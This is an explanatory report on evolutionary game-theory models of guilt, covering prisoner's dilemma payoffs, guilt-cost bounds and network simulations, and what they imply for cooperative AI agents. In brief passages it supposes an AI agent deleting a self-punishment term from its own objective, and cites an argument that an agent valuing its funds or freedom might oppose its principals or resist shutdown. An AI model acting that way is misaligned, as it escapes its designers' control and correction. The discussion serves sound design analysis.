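# What evolved-guilt models can and cannot teach designers of cooperative AI agents

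## Guilt, penalties and the games used to study them

Evolutionary models of guilt are simulations and equations in which some agents give up part of their earnings after acting selfishly, and the modeller tracks whether such agents spread or die out. Philosophers have used these models to explain human guilt, and some computer scientists also offer them as guidance for building machines. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, extended a 2017 model by Pereira and others and found that guilty agents can survive in a population and sometimes take it over. They concluded that a capacity for guilt can bring a system of agents to "an overall more cooperative outcome", even though guilty agents give up some of their earnings. Science News covered the claim for the public in *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, where Cimpeanu suggested that people may find it easier to trust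 an AI that seems to think as they do.

The agents in question are much simpler than that headline suggests. Each one follows one of six fixed rules about when to cooperate and when to pay, and none of them is a trained AI system. Whether an engineer should act on the claim depends on three questions:

- Does engineered guilt add anything to a penalty that the designer simply specifies, or to a sanction from outside?
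- Would an agent that can change its own objective keep the part that punishes it?
- Does a deduction from an agent's payoff capture guilt at all?

### A working account of guilt

In this report, guilt means discomfort at having wronged someone, the anticipation of that discomfort, and the urge to repair the harm. It differs from shame in that a person feels guilty for telling a lie but ashamed of being a liar.

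Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, draw on the psychological literature to link guilt to behaviour. People who anticipate guilt break fewer norms and cooperate more. People who already feel it apologise, give gifts, accept punishment and sometimes punish themselves. Others tend to forgive a wrongdoer who shows guilt and to punish that person less. Experiments give some direct support. In a study described in the University of Nottingham's *A 'guilt trip' is the road to cooperation* (2017), volunteers considered a scenario about shared energy use in the home. Guilt prompted them to repair the situation and helped to sustain cooperation, while anger led to retaliation. In a 2003 experiment cited by Cimpeanu and colleagues, Ketelaar and Au induced guilt in players who had been uncooperative, and those players then cooperated more.

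Game theory does not represent feelings, so modellers represent the behaviour that goes with guilt. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge this and concede that an organism can behave altruistically without feeling guilt. The concession does not undermine their work, because guilt did evolve in humans and they want to know under what conditions it could have. But it is central for designers of AI agents, who do not have to explain why an agent feels guilty and can use whatever produces cooperation most efficiently.

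### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Most of the models use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate, which means helping the partner at a cost to oneself, or to defect, which means refusing. Cimpeanu and colleagues illustrate their results with these payoffs to the player whose moves label the rows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 1 | S = −1 |
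| Defect | T = 2 | P = 0 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating in either column. Both players therefore have reason to defect, and both end with 0 when each could have had 1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game when it is played once, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

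The donation game is a version with simpler bookkeeping. A cooperator pays a cost c and hands the partner a benefit b, which is larger than c. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and setting b = 2 and c = 1 gives back the table above. The advantage of defecting is always exactly c, whatever the partner does. This is a useful yardstick for penalties: in a single round, a deduction of more than c from every defection makes cooperation the better move, and a smaller deduction does not. (Rosenstock and O'Connor use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the same game with one point added to every cell.)

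A single round leaves no time for repair, so guilt models have the same partners play repeatedly, for ten rounds in the main results of the 2025 paper. Against a partner who plays "grim trigger", cooperating until the first defection and defecting ever after, a constant defector collects 2 points in the first round and nothing in the other nine, while a constant cooperator collects 10 in total. Modellers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Grim trigger's weakness is that one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, guilt is useful after such a defection because it leads to an apology that the partner can believe.

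Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, point to the folk theorem, under which long repeated games have an enormous number of equilibria that together cover almost any reasonable payoff. Equilibrium analysis cannot be used to predict which equilibrium a population will reach, so the modeller also needs a rule for how behaviour changes.

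### Copying the successful and learning from reward

In an evolutionary model the rule is copying. Each agent carries a fixed strategy, plays its neighbours and adds up its payoffs, and the total is its fitness. In the 2025 network simulations an agent A then compares itself with one neighbour B, drawn at random, and adopts B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are the two fitness scores and β sets how strongly a difference in fitness matters. Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1. At that value A copies an equally successful neighbour half the time, a neighbour one point ahead 73% of the time, and a neighbour three points ahead 95% of the time. A even copies a neighbour one point behind in 27% of cases, so selection here is a tendency and not a strict contest.

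If agents only copy one another, they all eventually end up with the same strategy and can no longer change it. For populations in which everyone meets everyone, the 2025 analysis therefore adds rare random switches of strategy, which biologists would call mutations. These switches reintroduce strategies that had died out, so the modeller can calculate how much time the population spends with each one.

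In such a model, a guilty strategy is a rule such as "defect, pay, then cooperate", which agents follow without weighing anything up. The rule contains both the payment and the change of behaviour, so the payment does not cause the change. It only lowers the agent's score, which other agents go by when they copy strategies. When modellers report that guilt evolved, they mean that agents with this rule scored as well as the others despite the payment.

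Reinforcement learning differs in that the change happens within an agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes an agent that acts, receives a number called the reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps a score for every action in every situation. After each round, it moves the relevant score part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and a discounted estimate of what it can earn next. The agent does not need to know what others earn.

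Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, consider this the more promising model of people too. They cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for only about 62% of strategic choices, and others in which people responded more to what their neighbours did than to what they earned. However, learning from reward does not guarantee cooperation. In one study in the review, two Q-learners sustained high cooperation when they gave weight to past experience and future rewards, but ended up defecting when they ignored experience or gave little weight to future rewards.

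Wolfe and Plotkin's own simulations show how much the outcome depends on how agents change their strategies. In them, 2,500 agents played a repeated donation game in which c is half of b, as in the table above. Each agent repeatedly adjusted its own strategy in whatever direction most improved its payoff. When all the agents adjusted at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied from agent to agent, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Earlier work on the same family of strategies, with copying and mutation in place of learning, found that populations cycled indefinitely between cooperative and uncooperative phases. None of these agents had anything like guilt. But if the same game can end in three ways depending on how agents change, a finding that guilt spreads by copying is weak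 evidence about agents that learn, at least until someone tests it on learners.

### Where a cost for wrongdoing can sit

Suppose each defection in the game above loses the defector 1.5 points, which is more than c. The effect of this penalty and who can remove it both depend heavily on where it is applied.

A guilt penalty can be deducted from the payoff that selection acts on, as in a fitness-cost model of guilt, where the deduction is called the guilt cost (γ). An agent that defects against a cooperator and then loses 1.5 points to guilt keeps 0.5. A guiltless defector keeps 2, and its neighbours are more likely to copy it. Guilt survives in this model only if guilt-prone agents make up the loss elsewhere, for instance through cooperation in later rounds. No agent can remove the penalty from its own score while it keeps the strategy, but the penalty can easily disappear from the population,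 since an agent that copies a guiltless neighbour drops it along with the rest of its old strategy.

A designer can also build a penalty into the reward that a learner seeks. A fixed penalty is a deduction for a named act, here 1.5 for defecting. Cooperating then brings the learner a higher reward whether its partner cooperates (1 rather than 0.5) or defects (−1 rather than −1.5). The penalty is not deducted from the learner's actual earnings in the game.

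Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed how much a useful reward function can differ from fitness. Their simulated agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Every one that outperformed the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for being thirsty. The best penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only a narrow range around it worked well. The penalty did not count against the agent's fitness, and it raised fitness by sending the agent to the water in time.

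The discomfort of human guilt may well belong in this category. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that engineers supply the reward function in AI, whereas researchers trace animals' motivation to evolution. An unpleasant feeling that steers a person away from harmful quarrels could raise fitness without being a fitness cost itself. A fitness-cost model cannot represent this, because it subtracts guilt directly from the payoff.

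A designer can delete a fixed penalty at any time, but in the standard theory the agent cannot. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a convention about where to draw the agent's boundary, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular machine works this way. An agent with access to its own code or instructions might be able to remove a self-punishment term, meaning any part of its objective that lowers its score after a wrong act. Human guilt seems harder to switch off, which relates to the economist Robert Frank's theory that moral emotions help people make credible commitments.

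Finally, other agents or an institution can impose a penalty for defecting. This sanction applies whether or not the defector feels guilt, so a defector gains nothing by lacking a conscience. O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, explains that punishment at the right level stops mutual defection from being an equilibrium. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) works through a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an institution adds sanctions to the players' jail terms, and argues that agents able to look ahead will avoid acts that build up future penalties.

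A sanctioned agent cannot cancel its penalty, but the enforcers can. They often have a reason to, because punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent would rather leave it to others. In some designs, offenders can also avoid sanctions by leaving the institution that imposes them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language-model agents played a public goods game, in which group members contribute to a common pool and share the proceeds. In every round, each agent chose between an institution with sanctions and one without.

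Who writes the rules also seems to matter. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that language-model agents agreed on by deliberation with rules that an outside optimiser evolved for them. One evolved rule told agents to spend a token of their own to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10 in the previous round. One rule from deliberation said that shortfalls would be deducted "automatically", but nothing in the simulation made any deduction. The paper concludes that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. This is better read as a plausible pattern than as a measured effect, because the paper sorted its 30 deliberation runs by matching keywords in the rules, a fairly coarse method.

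A sanction also has to take away something the agent values. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that fines and imprisonment may not deter AI agents, which do not value money or freedom by default. Giving them these values could backfire, because an agent that cares about its own funds may come into conflict with the people it works for, and one that cares about its freedom may resist being shut down. Rosenstock raised a similar difficulty with self-imposed penalties when Science News asked her about the 2025 model. She said that for a present-day chatbot, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry," and she could not easily name a verifiable cost for an AI other than actual money leaving an account.

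## Evolutionary models in which guilt costs the agent payoff

Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents that punish themselves after defecting can spread among agents that do not, but only if their guilt depends on how the partner behaves and reduces their payoff by neither too little nor too much. The 2025 paper keeps nearly all of this model and adds to it.

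### A counter, a threshold and a cost

Each agent has a guilt level g, which starts at 0, and a fixed guilt threshold G. Every act that the agent counts as wrong raises g by 1. Once g reaches G, the agent can relieve its guilt by apologising or, if it cannot apologise, by punishing itself. Either way it loses γ points, the guilt cost, and g falls by 1. The partner does not receive these points, whereas in some earlier models by members of the same group the apologiser compensated the victim.

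The counter resembles a 2009 design for armed robots by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and a colleague. The robot's guilt score rises after each wrongful lethal act, and at a set level the robot loses the use of its weapons. In the 2017 model, guilt lowers the agent's payoff but does not restrict what it can do.

The main results use only the two extreme thresholds. An agent with an infinite threshold never pays, and an agent with G = 0 pays after every defection. Combined with rules for when to cooperate, these give five strategies:

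- C always cooperates and has no guilt.
- D always defects and has no guilt.
- CGC always cooperates and would pay if it ever defected.
- DGD, the unrepentant strategy, defects in every round and pays γ every time.
- DGC, the repairing strategy, defects in the first round, pays γ once, and then cooperates.

CGC never defects, so it never incurs the guilt cost and gets the same payoff as C. The table below omits CGC and shows each row strategy's average payoff per round over a match of Ω rounds. These payoffs are for the model with non-social guilt, which an agent feels after defecting, whatever its partner does.

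| | Against C | Against D | Against DGD | Against DGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | R | S | S | (S + (Ω−1)R)/Ω |
| D | T | P | P | (P + (Ω−1)T)/Ω |
| DGD | T − γ | P − γ | P − γ | (P + (Ω−1)T)/Ω − γ |
| DGC | (T − γ + (Ω−1)R)/Ω | (P − γ + (Ω−1)S)/Ω | (P − γ + (Ω−1)S)/Ω | (P − γ + (Ω−1)R)/Ω |

For example, in the bottom right entry, two DGC agents both defect in the first round, so each gets P and loses γ. They then cooperate for the remaining Ω − 1 rounds and get R in each.

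### Why non-social guilt loses to plain defection

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1), ten rounds and a guilt cost of 1.1, non-social DGC averages −1.01 per round against a defector, while another defector would get 0. Against a DGC partner, DGC averages 0.79 and a defector averages 1.8. Defectors earn more against both kinds of partner, so DGC does worse in any mixture of the two.

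Lowering the guilt cost does not make DGC competitive with defectors. With γ at 0, DGC would still get −0.9 and 0.9 where a defector gets 0 and 1.8. DGC loses payoff mostly because it changes its behaviour. After one round it cooperates unconditionally, so a defector can exploit it for the other nine. Pereira and colleagues calculated that the population would spend practically all its time as defectors at guilt costs of 0.5, 1.1 and 10.

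Another version of the model therefore uses social guilt, where an agent feels guilty after defecting only if its partner cooperated, or if the partner defected and also lost payoff through guilt. The paper argues that guilt over harming someone makes little sense when that person is trying to harm you, as in war.

Only three entries in the table change, and all three involve D. A defector neither cooperates nor pays, so a guilty agent owes it nothing. DGD stops paying when it meets D, and DGC goes on defecting. D against DGC, DGD against D, and DGC against D all become P. With the same numbers as before, the payoffs are now:

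| | Against C | Against D | Against DGD | Against DGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.80 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DGD | 0.90 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.70 |
| DGC | 0.99 | 0 | −1.01 | 0.79 |

Defectors have lost their victims. DGC gets the same 0 as they do when it meets one of them, and 0.79 when it meets its own kind. (No strategy on the list withholds cooperation from defectors without having guilt, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the guilt.)

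### The bounds on the guilt cost

To compare strategies two at a time, the authors use risk dominance. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B if a single A agent is more likely to take over a population of B than a single B agent is to take over a population of A. In a large population this holds when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

where π(A,B) is what A earns against B. In other words, A does better than B in a population split evenly between them.

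For DGC against D, the social version gives

(P − γ + (Ω−1)R)/Ω + P > P + P

which simplifies to γ < (Ω−1)(R − P). DGC pays the guilt cost once per match and in return gets R in place of P in each later round. The payment is worth making as long as it is smaller than the total gain.

For DGC against DGD the condition is

(P − γ + (Ω−1)R)/Ω + (P − γ + (Ω−1)S)/Ω > (P + (Ω−1)T)/Ω − γ + P − γ

Multiplying through by Ω and collecting terms leaves γ > (T + P − R − S)/2. In the donation game the right-hand side is just c. Putting the two conditions together gives

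c < γ < (Ω−1)(b − c)

With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, the guilt cost has to lie between 1 and 9.

The lower bound exists because DGC, the repairing strategy, treats a partner's acceptance of the guilt penalty γ as a sign of good faith, even if the partner keeps defecting. Against DGD, it cooperates from the second round on, while DGD keeps defecting and losing γ each round. DGD gains c from each defection, so exploiting DGC is worthwhile whenever γ is below c. A fixed penalty on every defection has to pass the same threshold in a single round.

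Pereira and colleagues also let agents tolerate some wrongdoing before they react. With a threshold of G, a DGC agent defects G + 1 times before it incurs the guilt cost and starts cooperating. The lower bound on the guilt cost stays at c, and the upper bound falls to (Ω−G−1)(R − P). With G = 5 and ten rounds, the guilt cost would have to lie between 1 and 4. Tolerance also delays cooperation, so over ten rounds two DGC agents cooperate 90% of the time when G = 0 and only 40% when G = 5. DGC remained common over a wide range of thresholds, but cooperation was highest at the smallest threshold that kept DGC common.

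### How often the repairing strategy actually prevails

A guilt cost of 1.1 falls barely within the bounds. DGC narrowly beats DGD, −0.22 to −0.40, though the two strategies do badly together. It also beats D, 0.79 to 0, but loses to unconditional cooperators, 1.78 to 1.80, because they don't defect in the first round and incur no guilt cost. Defectors then easily beat the cooperators.

In calculations for a population of 100, a single agent whose strategy made no difference to its payoff would have a 1% chance of taking over by luck. The chance is about 7% for a DGC agent among defectors, about 1.6% for a cooperator among DGC agents, and 63% for a defector among cooperators. The population therefore cycles from defectors to DGC to cooperators and back to defectors, staying longest at DGC because cooperators are unlikely to replace DGC agents. Over the long run, it spends 67% of its time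 as DGC, 30% as defectors, and about 2% each as cooperators and CGC. Allowing for the first-round defections, roughly 64% of all moves are cooperative, compared with close to zero under non-social guilt.

This is a real improvement, but it is sensitive to the guilt cost γ. DGC risk-dominates DGD when γ > c, but cooperators risk-dominate DGC under the same condition, so no guilt cost lets DGC beat both. A cost below c lets in DGD agents, which bear the guilt cost and keep defecting. A cost above c lets in guiltless cooperators, and defectors soon follow. The cooperators' advantage over DGC is 2(γ − c)/Ω, which is 0.02 at γ = 1.1 but 0.8 at γ = 5. At γ = 5, a single cooperator would take over a DGC population about a third of the time.

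DGC is therefore the most common strategy over a much narrower range of guilt costs than the bounds of 1 and 9 suggest. Pereira and colleagues put the range at roughly 1.0 to 1.5 when b is twice c, and roughly 1.0 to 5.0 when b is four times c, where the analytic bounds are 1 and 27. The published payoffs seem to imply an even narrower range in the second case, about 1.0 to 1.7. Under either estimate, defectors can be the most common even when the guilt cost is well inside the analytic bounds, because risk dominance compares only two strategies at a time and doesn't account for a population moving from one to the other through a third. Where Pereira and colleagues searched for the guilt cost at which DGC was most common, it was never much above c, even in matches of 1,000 rounds.

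Guilt also lowers the payoff of the agents that have it. A population of DGC agents averages 0.79 per round, compared with 1 for a population of cooperators. About half of the shortfall comes from the opening round of mutual defection, and the rest comes from the penalty for guilt.

### Adding a cost for watching the partner

Social guilt requires an agent to know whether its partner has paid the cost of guilt. The 2017 model gives agents this knowledge at no cost. Cimpeanu and colleagues argued that reading another agent's state and showing one's own both take effort, so they charged socially guilty agents an extra social cost, γs. Non-social agents avoid this cost because they need to know only their own actions.

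The later model also includes both social and non-social guilt in the same population, unlike the earlier one. DGC and DGD each have a social version (DGCS and DGDS) and a non-social version (DGCN and DGDN), which makes six strategies with C and D. CGC is omitted because it duplicated C.

The repairing social strategy, DGCS, now has to meet three conditions to risk-dominate the strategies that always defect:

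- against the social unrepentant strategy, γ + γs > c;
- against the non-social unrepentant strategy, (Ω−1)(γ − c) > γs;
- against plain defectors, γ + (Ω+1)γs < (Ω−1)(b − c).

The social cost matters much more than the guilt cost in the last condition. DGCS incurs the guilt cost once when it meets its own kind and never when it meets a defector, but it has to keep watching a defector, and so incurs the social cost, in every round. With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, the condition becomes γ + 11γs < 9. Since γ must be above 1, the social cost has to stay below about 0.73. At b = 4 the limit rises to about 2.4.

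When nearly everyone is guilt-prone, watching the partner brings no benefit, and non-social DGCN agents avoid the social cost of doing so. They risk-dominate DGCS whenever that cost, γs, is above zero, however small. Defectors always risk-dominate DGCN, and if the costs are low enough, DGCS risk-dominates defectors, which starts the cycle again. Guiltless cooperators can set off a similar cycle, as in the 2017 model. In both cases, agents without a guard against defectors earn more while defectors are absent, so the population loses its protection.

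In a well-mixed population, where everyone can meet everyone, the results agreed with this analysis. Social guilt was most common when the guilt cost was near c, and it needed a low social cost. At higher guilt costs, defectors took over even though DGCS still beat them one on one, because the population kept shifting from DGCS to cooperators. Non-social guilt did not become established.

### Guilt on grids and networks

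The claim that guilt has an evolutionary advantage rests largely on simulations in which agents meet only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues used two networks, both with an average of four links per agent. One was a square lattice of 900 agents whose edges wrapped around, so that every agent had four neighbours. The other was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents, in which most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many.

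The simulations began with the six strategies in equal numbers. The agents played and copied one another for a million steps, and the results are averages over the last 100,000. Each setting was repeated 30 times on the lattice and 20 times on each of ten scale-free networks.

DGCS dominated on the lattice at guilt costs from about 1 to 8 when b = 2 and the social cost was 0 or 0.1. In the 2017 model's well-mixed population, DGC was the most common strategy only up to a guilt cost of about 1.5. Non-social guilt also survived on the lattice when the guilt cost was intermediate and the social cost was 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

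Clustering explains this. Agents copy their neighbours, so agents with the same strategy tend to end up next to each other, and an agent inside a cooperative cluster rarely meets a defector. This protects guiltless cooperators as well as guilt-prone agents. At b = 4, unconditional cooperators dominated the lattice over a wide range of guilt costs and social costs. If an agent's position already shields it from defectors, guilt lowers its payoff and brings little benefit. At b = 4, two cooperators earn 3 per round, whereas two DGCS agents with a guilt cost of 2 and no social cost earn 2.5.

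DGCS took over from the cooperators at b = 4 once the guilt cost was high enough. By the pairwise conditions, a higher guilt cost should instead help cooperators against DGCS. The formulas for well-mixed populations can therefore get the direction of an effect wrong on a network.

Scale-free networks gave similar results to the lattice at b = 2, with slightly less cooperation at a social cost of 0.5. At b = 4 they produced more cooperation than the lattice, and non-social guilt became common at every cost tried. The paper describes this as remarkable because agents with non-social guilt are easy to exploit. Scale-free networks are known to support a good deal of cooperation without guilt, as cooperators gather around the hubs, so some of the cooperation at b = 4 would have occurred anyway. The paper's plots mark this baseline where it applies.

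The results also aren't quite comparable with those for well-mixed populations, because an agent's fitness there is its average payoff, while on a network it is the sum of its payoffs from all its neighbours. With the same selection strength, β = 1, payoff differences are therefore weighted about four times as heavily on the lattice, and more heavily still at a hub. Clustering is still a plausible cause of the wider range, but part of the effect may come from stronger selection.

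The same six strategies can lead to defection, social guilt, a mixture that includes non-social guilt, or cooperation without guilt, depending on who meets whom and how much cooperation is worth. Rosenstock, who had no part in the 2025 study, told Science News that simulations involve many assumptions and that a single simulation cannot support strong conclusions. She valued the paper as "an exploration of the possibility space", meaning the conditions under which guilt can and cannot last.

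### Guilt as an apology for a mistake

The guilt-prone agents in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model intend to cooperate but sometimes defect by mistake, whereas DGC agents defect on purpose at the start of every match. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues point out this contrast in *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, a companion paper to the 2017 model.

In each round of that model, an agent has a small chance, usually 1%, of making the opposite of the move it intended. After each round, the match continues with a fixed probability. When that probability is 95%, a match lasts 20 rounds on average.

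A guilt-prone agent plays grim trigger, except that it gives up some payoff to apologise after defecting and resumes cooperating with a partner that apologises. It competes with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, ordinary grim triggers and "fakers". A faker defects and apologises in every round, and each apology succeeds with probability p. Once an apology fails, the faker's partner stops cooperating for the rest of the match.

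If apologising reduces an agent's payoff, it can keep fakers out. A guilt-prone agent takes the loss once and returns to a long run of mutual cooperation, whereas a faker has to take it again for each round of exploitation.

If fake apologies always worked, a faker would earn 3 (the temptation payoff in this model) minus the cost of the apology in every round against a guilt-prone partner. Two guilt-prone partners earn about 2 each, so the apology would have to cost more than 1, the value of c in this game, for faking to earn less. The 2017 model has the same lower bound because its unrepentant strategy is in effect a faker that everyone believes. Once partners can detect some fake apologies, a much lower cost is enough. An apology that is free and always convincing, which is roughly what a chatbot can produce, gives no protection against fakers.

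Rosenstock and O'Connor first asked when guilt-proneness is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents with another strategy cannot invade a population that has it. Against fakers, it is stable if apologizing lowers an agent's payoff enough or if apologies are hard enough to fake, and longer matches relax both requirements. Against the other strategies, it is stable only if matches are long and apologizing lowers payoff fairly little. Unconditional defection is always stable, and so is grim trigger as long as apologizing lowers payoff at all. Unconditional cooperation and faking are never stable. Plain defectors replace fakers because they don't lose payoff by apologizing.

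A stable strategy may still be unlikely to arise, so the model was also run 10,000 times from different starting mixtures, without grim trigger, to count how often the population became guilt-prone. When fakers succeeded 95% of the time, this happened most often at an apology cost of 0.4. When they succeeded 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. When fakes were easier to detect, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it reduced guilt-prone agents' payoffs and wasn't needed to deter fakers. Guilt did best when apologies cost fakers more than sincere apologisers, as might happen if people demand more from someone whose remorse looks doubtful.

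Adding grim trigger helped guilt-prone agents when apologizing reduced their payoff only slightly, because it hurt them less than it hurt defectors and fakers. When apologizing reduced payoff a lot, grim trigger did so well that it displaced guilt-proneness. The 2017 and 2025 models include no such strategy.

In both models, the cost of guilt has to be large enough to deter agents that would accept it and keep defecting, and any higher cost does harm. The 2017 model always requires this cost, with γ greater than c, because agents judge one another's sincerity only by the payoff they give up. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, agents don't need the cost if they are good at telling real remorse from fake.

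### First appearances and mistakes

None of these models explains where guilt comes from. In the 2017 model, a random switch of strategy can turn a defector into a complete DGC agent, which gives up payoff, reforms, recognises when others do the same and responds to it. These traits are not much use separately. DGD, which gives up payoff but does not reform, loses to plain defectors, and so does the non-social DGC, which reforms without watching its partner.

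Even with the complete strategy, a lone DGC agent among defectors earns exactly what they earn, and it begins to gain only when a second one appears. With a social cost, it starts out earning less than the defectors. The network simulations start with each strategy at a sixth of the population, so they test only whether guilt can persist and spread once it is common. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge a similar gap in their account, which does not explain how apologising and forgiving became linked. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite an argument by the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem that guilt could emerge only with the support of empathy, but the model's only representation of empathy is the fee for watching a partner.

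The 2017 and 2025 models also leave out noise, so their agents never defect by accident or misread whether a partner has paid. Accidental defections might not matter much. If each agent defected by accident in 1% of rounds and paid 1.1 each time, its guilt would cost it about 0.01 per round. Misreading a partner looks more dangerous. A DGC agent goes on defecting against a partner that has defected without paying, so if it overlooked a payment in the first round, it could keep defecting against a partner that had paid and was now cooperating. That partner would gain nothing from the guilt cost it had paid.

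## Whether a payoff cost captures human guilt

An agent that defects, loses γ points and then cooperates behaves in some ways like a guilty person. The clearest defence of calling this guilt comes from O'Connor's *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016), and Rosenstock and O'Connor later restated it. If a model shows that a behaviour benefits individuals in some environment, and psychologists know that an emotion causes this behaviour in humans, then selection should favour the emotion in that environment too. For example, people in a group that punishes thieves benefit from not stealing from their friends. People who expect to feel guilty steal less, so selection should favour a tendency towards guilt in such a group.

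The argument doesn't require that only guilt can produce the behaviour. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare guilt to the giraffe's long neck, which evolved for reaching leaves even though animals can feed themselves in other ways. In their model, "guilt-prone" names a behavioural strategy, which they chose because it matches what a guilty person would do.

### How far the argument reaches

Inferring that an emotion would evolve because one of its behaviours would is less secure than it looks, because an emotion has many effects and selection acts on all of them together. Ramsey and Deem, in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* (2022), cite clinical studies that link guilt-proneness to depression, self-loathing and anxiety. A model in which apologising is beneficial does not show that the combination of apologising and proneness to depression is beneficial. Rosenstock and O'Connor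 allow for this by stating their results as conditionals that hold other things being equal.

A behaviour can also have several causes. Sympathy, fear and shame all keep people from cheating, and a model that rewards honesty rewards each of them. The philosophers Ramsey and Deem raise this objection against Robert Frank's theory that guilt evolved partly because it earned people a good reputation. Others can see that someone keeps agreements, but not whether guilt, sympathy or fear is the reason, so the reputation benefits whichever disposition the person has. In Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016), Ramsey and Deem note that game theory gives definite answers because the modeller specifies the strategies and conditions in advance. Those answers concern a behavioural trait and leave open which emotion is behind it.

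Fitness-cost models also leave out the effect of anticipating guilt. Rosenstock and O'Connor give the example of two hunters who have agreed to hunt a stag, which takes both of them. One is tempted to chase a hare instead. If the thought of feeling guilty keeps that hunter to the plan, both eat better and neither loses anything. In a fitness-cost model, guilt affects the results only when it lowers an agent's payoff. Such a model cannot represent the difference between a conscience that always works and no conscience, as the identical payoffs of CGC and C illustrate.

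The argument's middle step doesn't apply to artificial agents. Psychologists can show that guilt causes apologies in humans, but there is no such fact about simulated agents or the systems an engineer might build. A model can show that defecting, taking a payoff loss and then cooperating does well among certain kinds of machines. That is a reason to build the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anything else about guilt is worth copying.

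### What a deduction leaves out

Human guilt has at least four parts that a designer might want, and the payoff models represent them unevenly.

| Part of human guilt | Nearest equivalent in the 2017 and 2025 models | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Judging oneself responsible | A counter that rises after a defection | Which acts lead to amends |
| Concern for the person harmed | None, since the victim receives nothing | Who benefits, and by how much |
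| A drive to repair | A switch to cooperation in DGC, none in DGD | Whether cooperation resumes |
| Discomfort | Lost payoff, γ | Deterrence, and how others respond |

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), a later paper on the same kind of model, describes guilt as involving the thought that one has transgressed, with survivor guilt as an exception, but the agents in these models have no such thought. A social agent checks whether its partner cooperated or showed guilt, but not whether it caused the harm itself, meant it or could have avoided it. These questions hardly arise in a two-player game with no mistakes, but they arise constantly for an agent that works with others on a long task, where the agent that notices a fault is often not the one that introduced it.

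Concern for the victim matters because it leads a guilty person to make amends to the victim, whereas the payoff an agent loses through γ goes to nobody. If someone broke a neighbour's window and then burned enough money to buy a new one, they would be poorer, but the neighbour would still have a broken window.

Discomfort and lost fitness can each occur without the other. A person may feel terrible for an evening and lose nothing, or pay a fine without regret. An engineer who wants the deterrent effect of discomfort needs to add a term to the agent's reward, and a result about which strategies get copied does not determine how large that term should be.

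### Experiments on guilt and cooperation

The argument from behaviour to emotion depends on the assumption that guilt makes people cooperate. Much of the evidence goes back to Ketelaar and Au's two studies of 2003, which Kjell and Thompson (2013) describe in *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour*. In the first, volunteers played 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma to show how cooperative they were. Some then wrote about an event that had made them feel guilty and the others about an ordinary day, and everyone played 40 more rounds. Among people who had been uncooperative, those who had written about guilt now cooperated more. The effect appeared only in the first 10 of these later rounds, and not among people who were already fairly cooperative.

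This reform is much weaker than DGC's, which lasts for the rest of the match with a decent partner. But guilt about a forgotten birthday gives people little reason to treat a stranger in a game better. In Ketelaar and Au's second study, players who felt guilty about their own selfishness in the game cooperated more a week later. This is closer to what the models describe, but it is harder to interpret because this guilt depends on the player's own choices and character. People who feel bad about being selfish may be more willing to cooperate anyway.

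Later experiments by other groups found similar effects in a game that people play only once. In one, de Hooge and colleagues gave each player ten coins worth €0.50, and every coin a player passed to the partner doubled in value. Guilt again increased cooperation, but shame did not. Nelissen and colleagues found that guilt made selfish players more cooperative, while fear made cooperative players less so.

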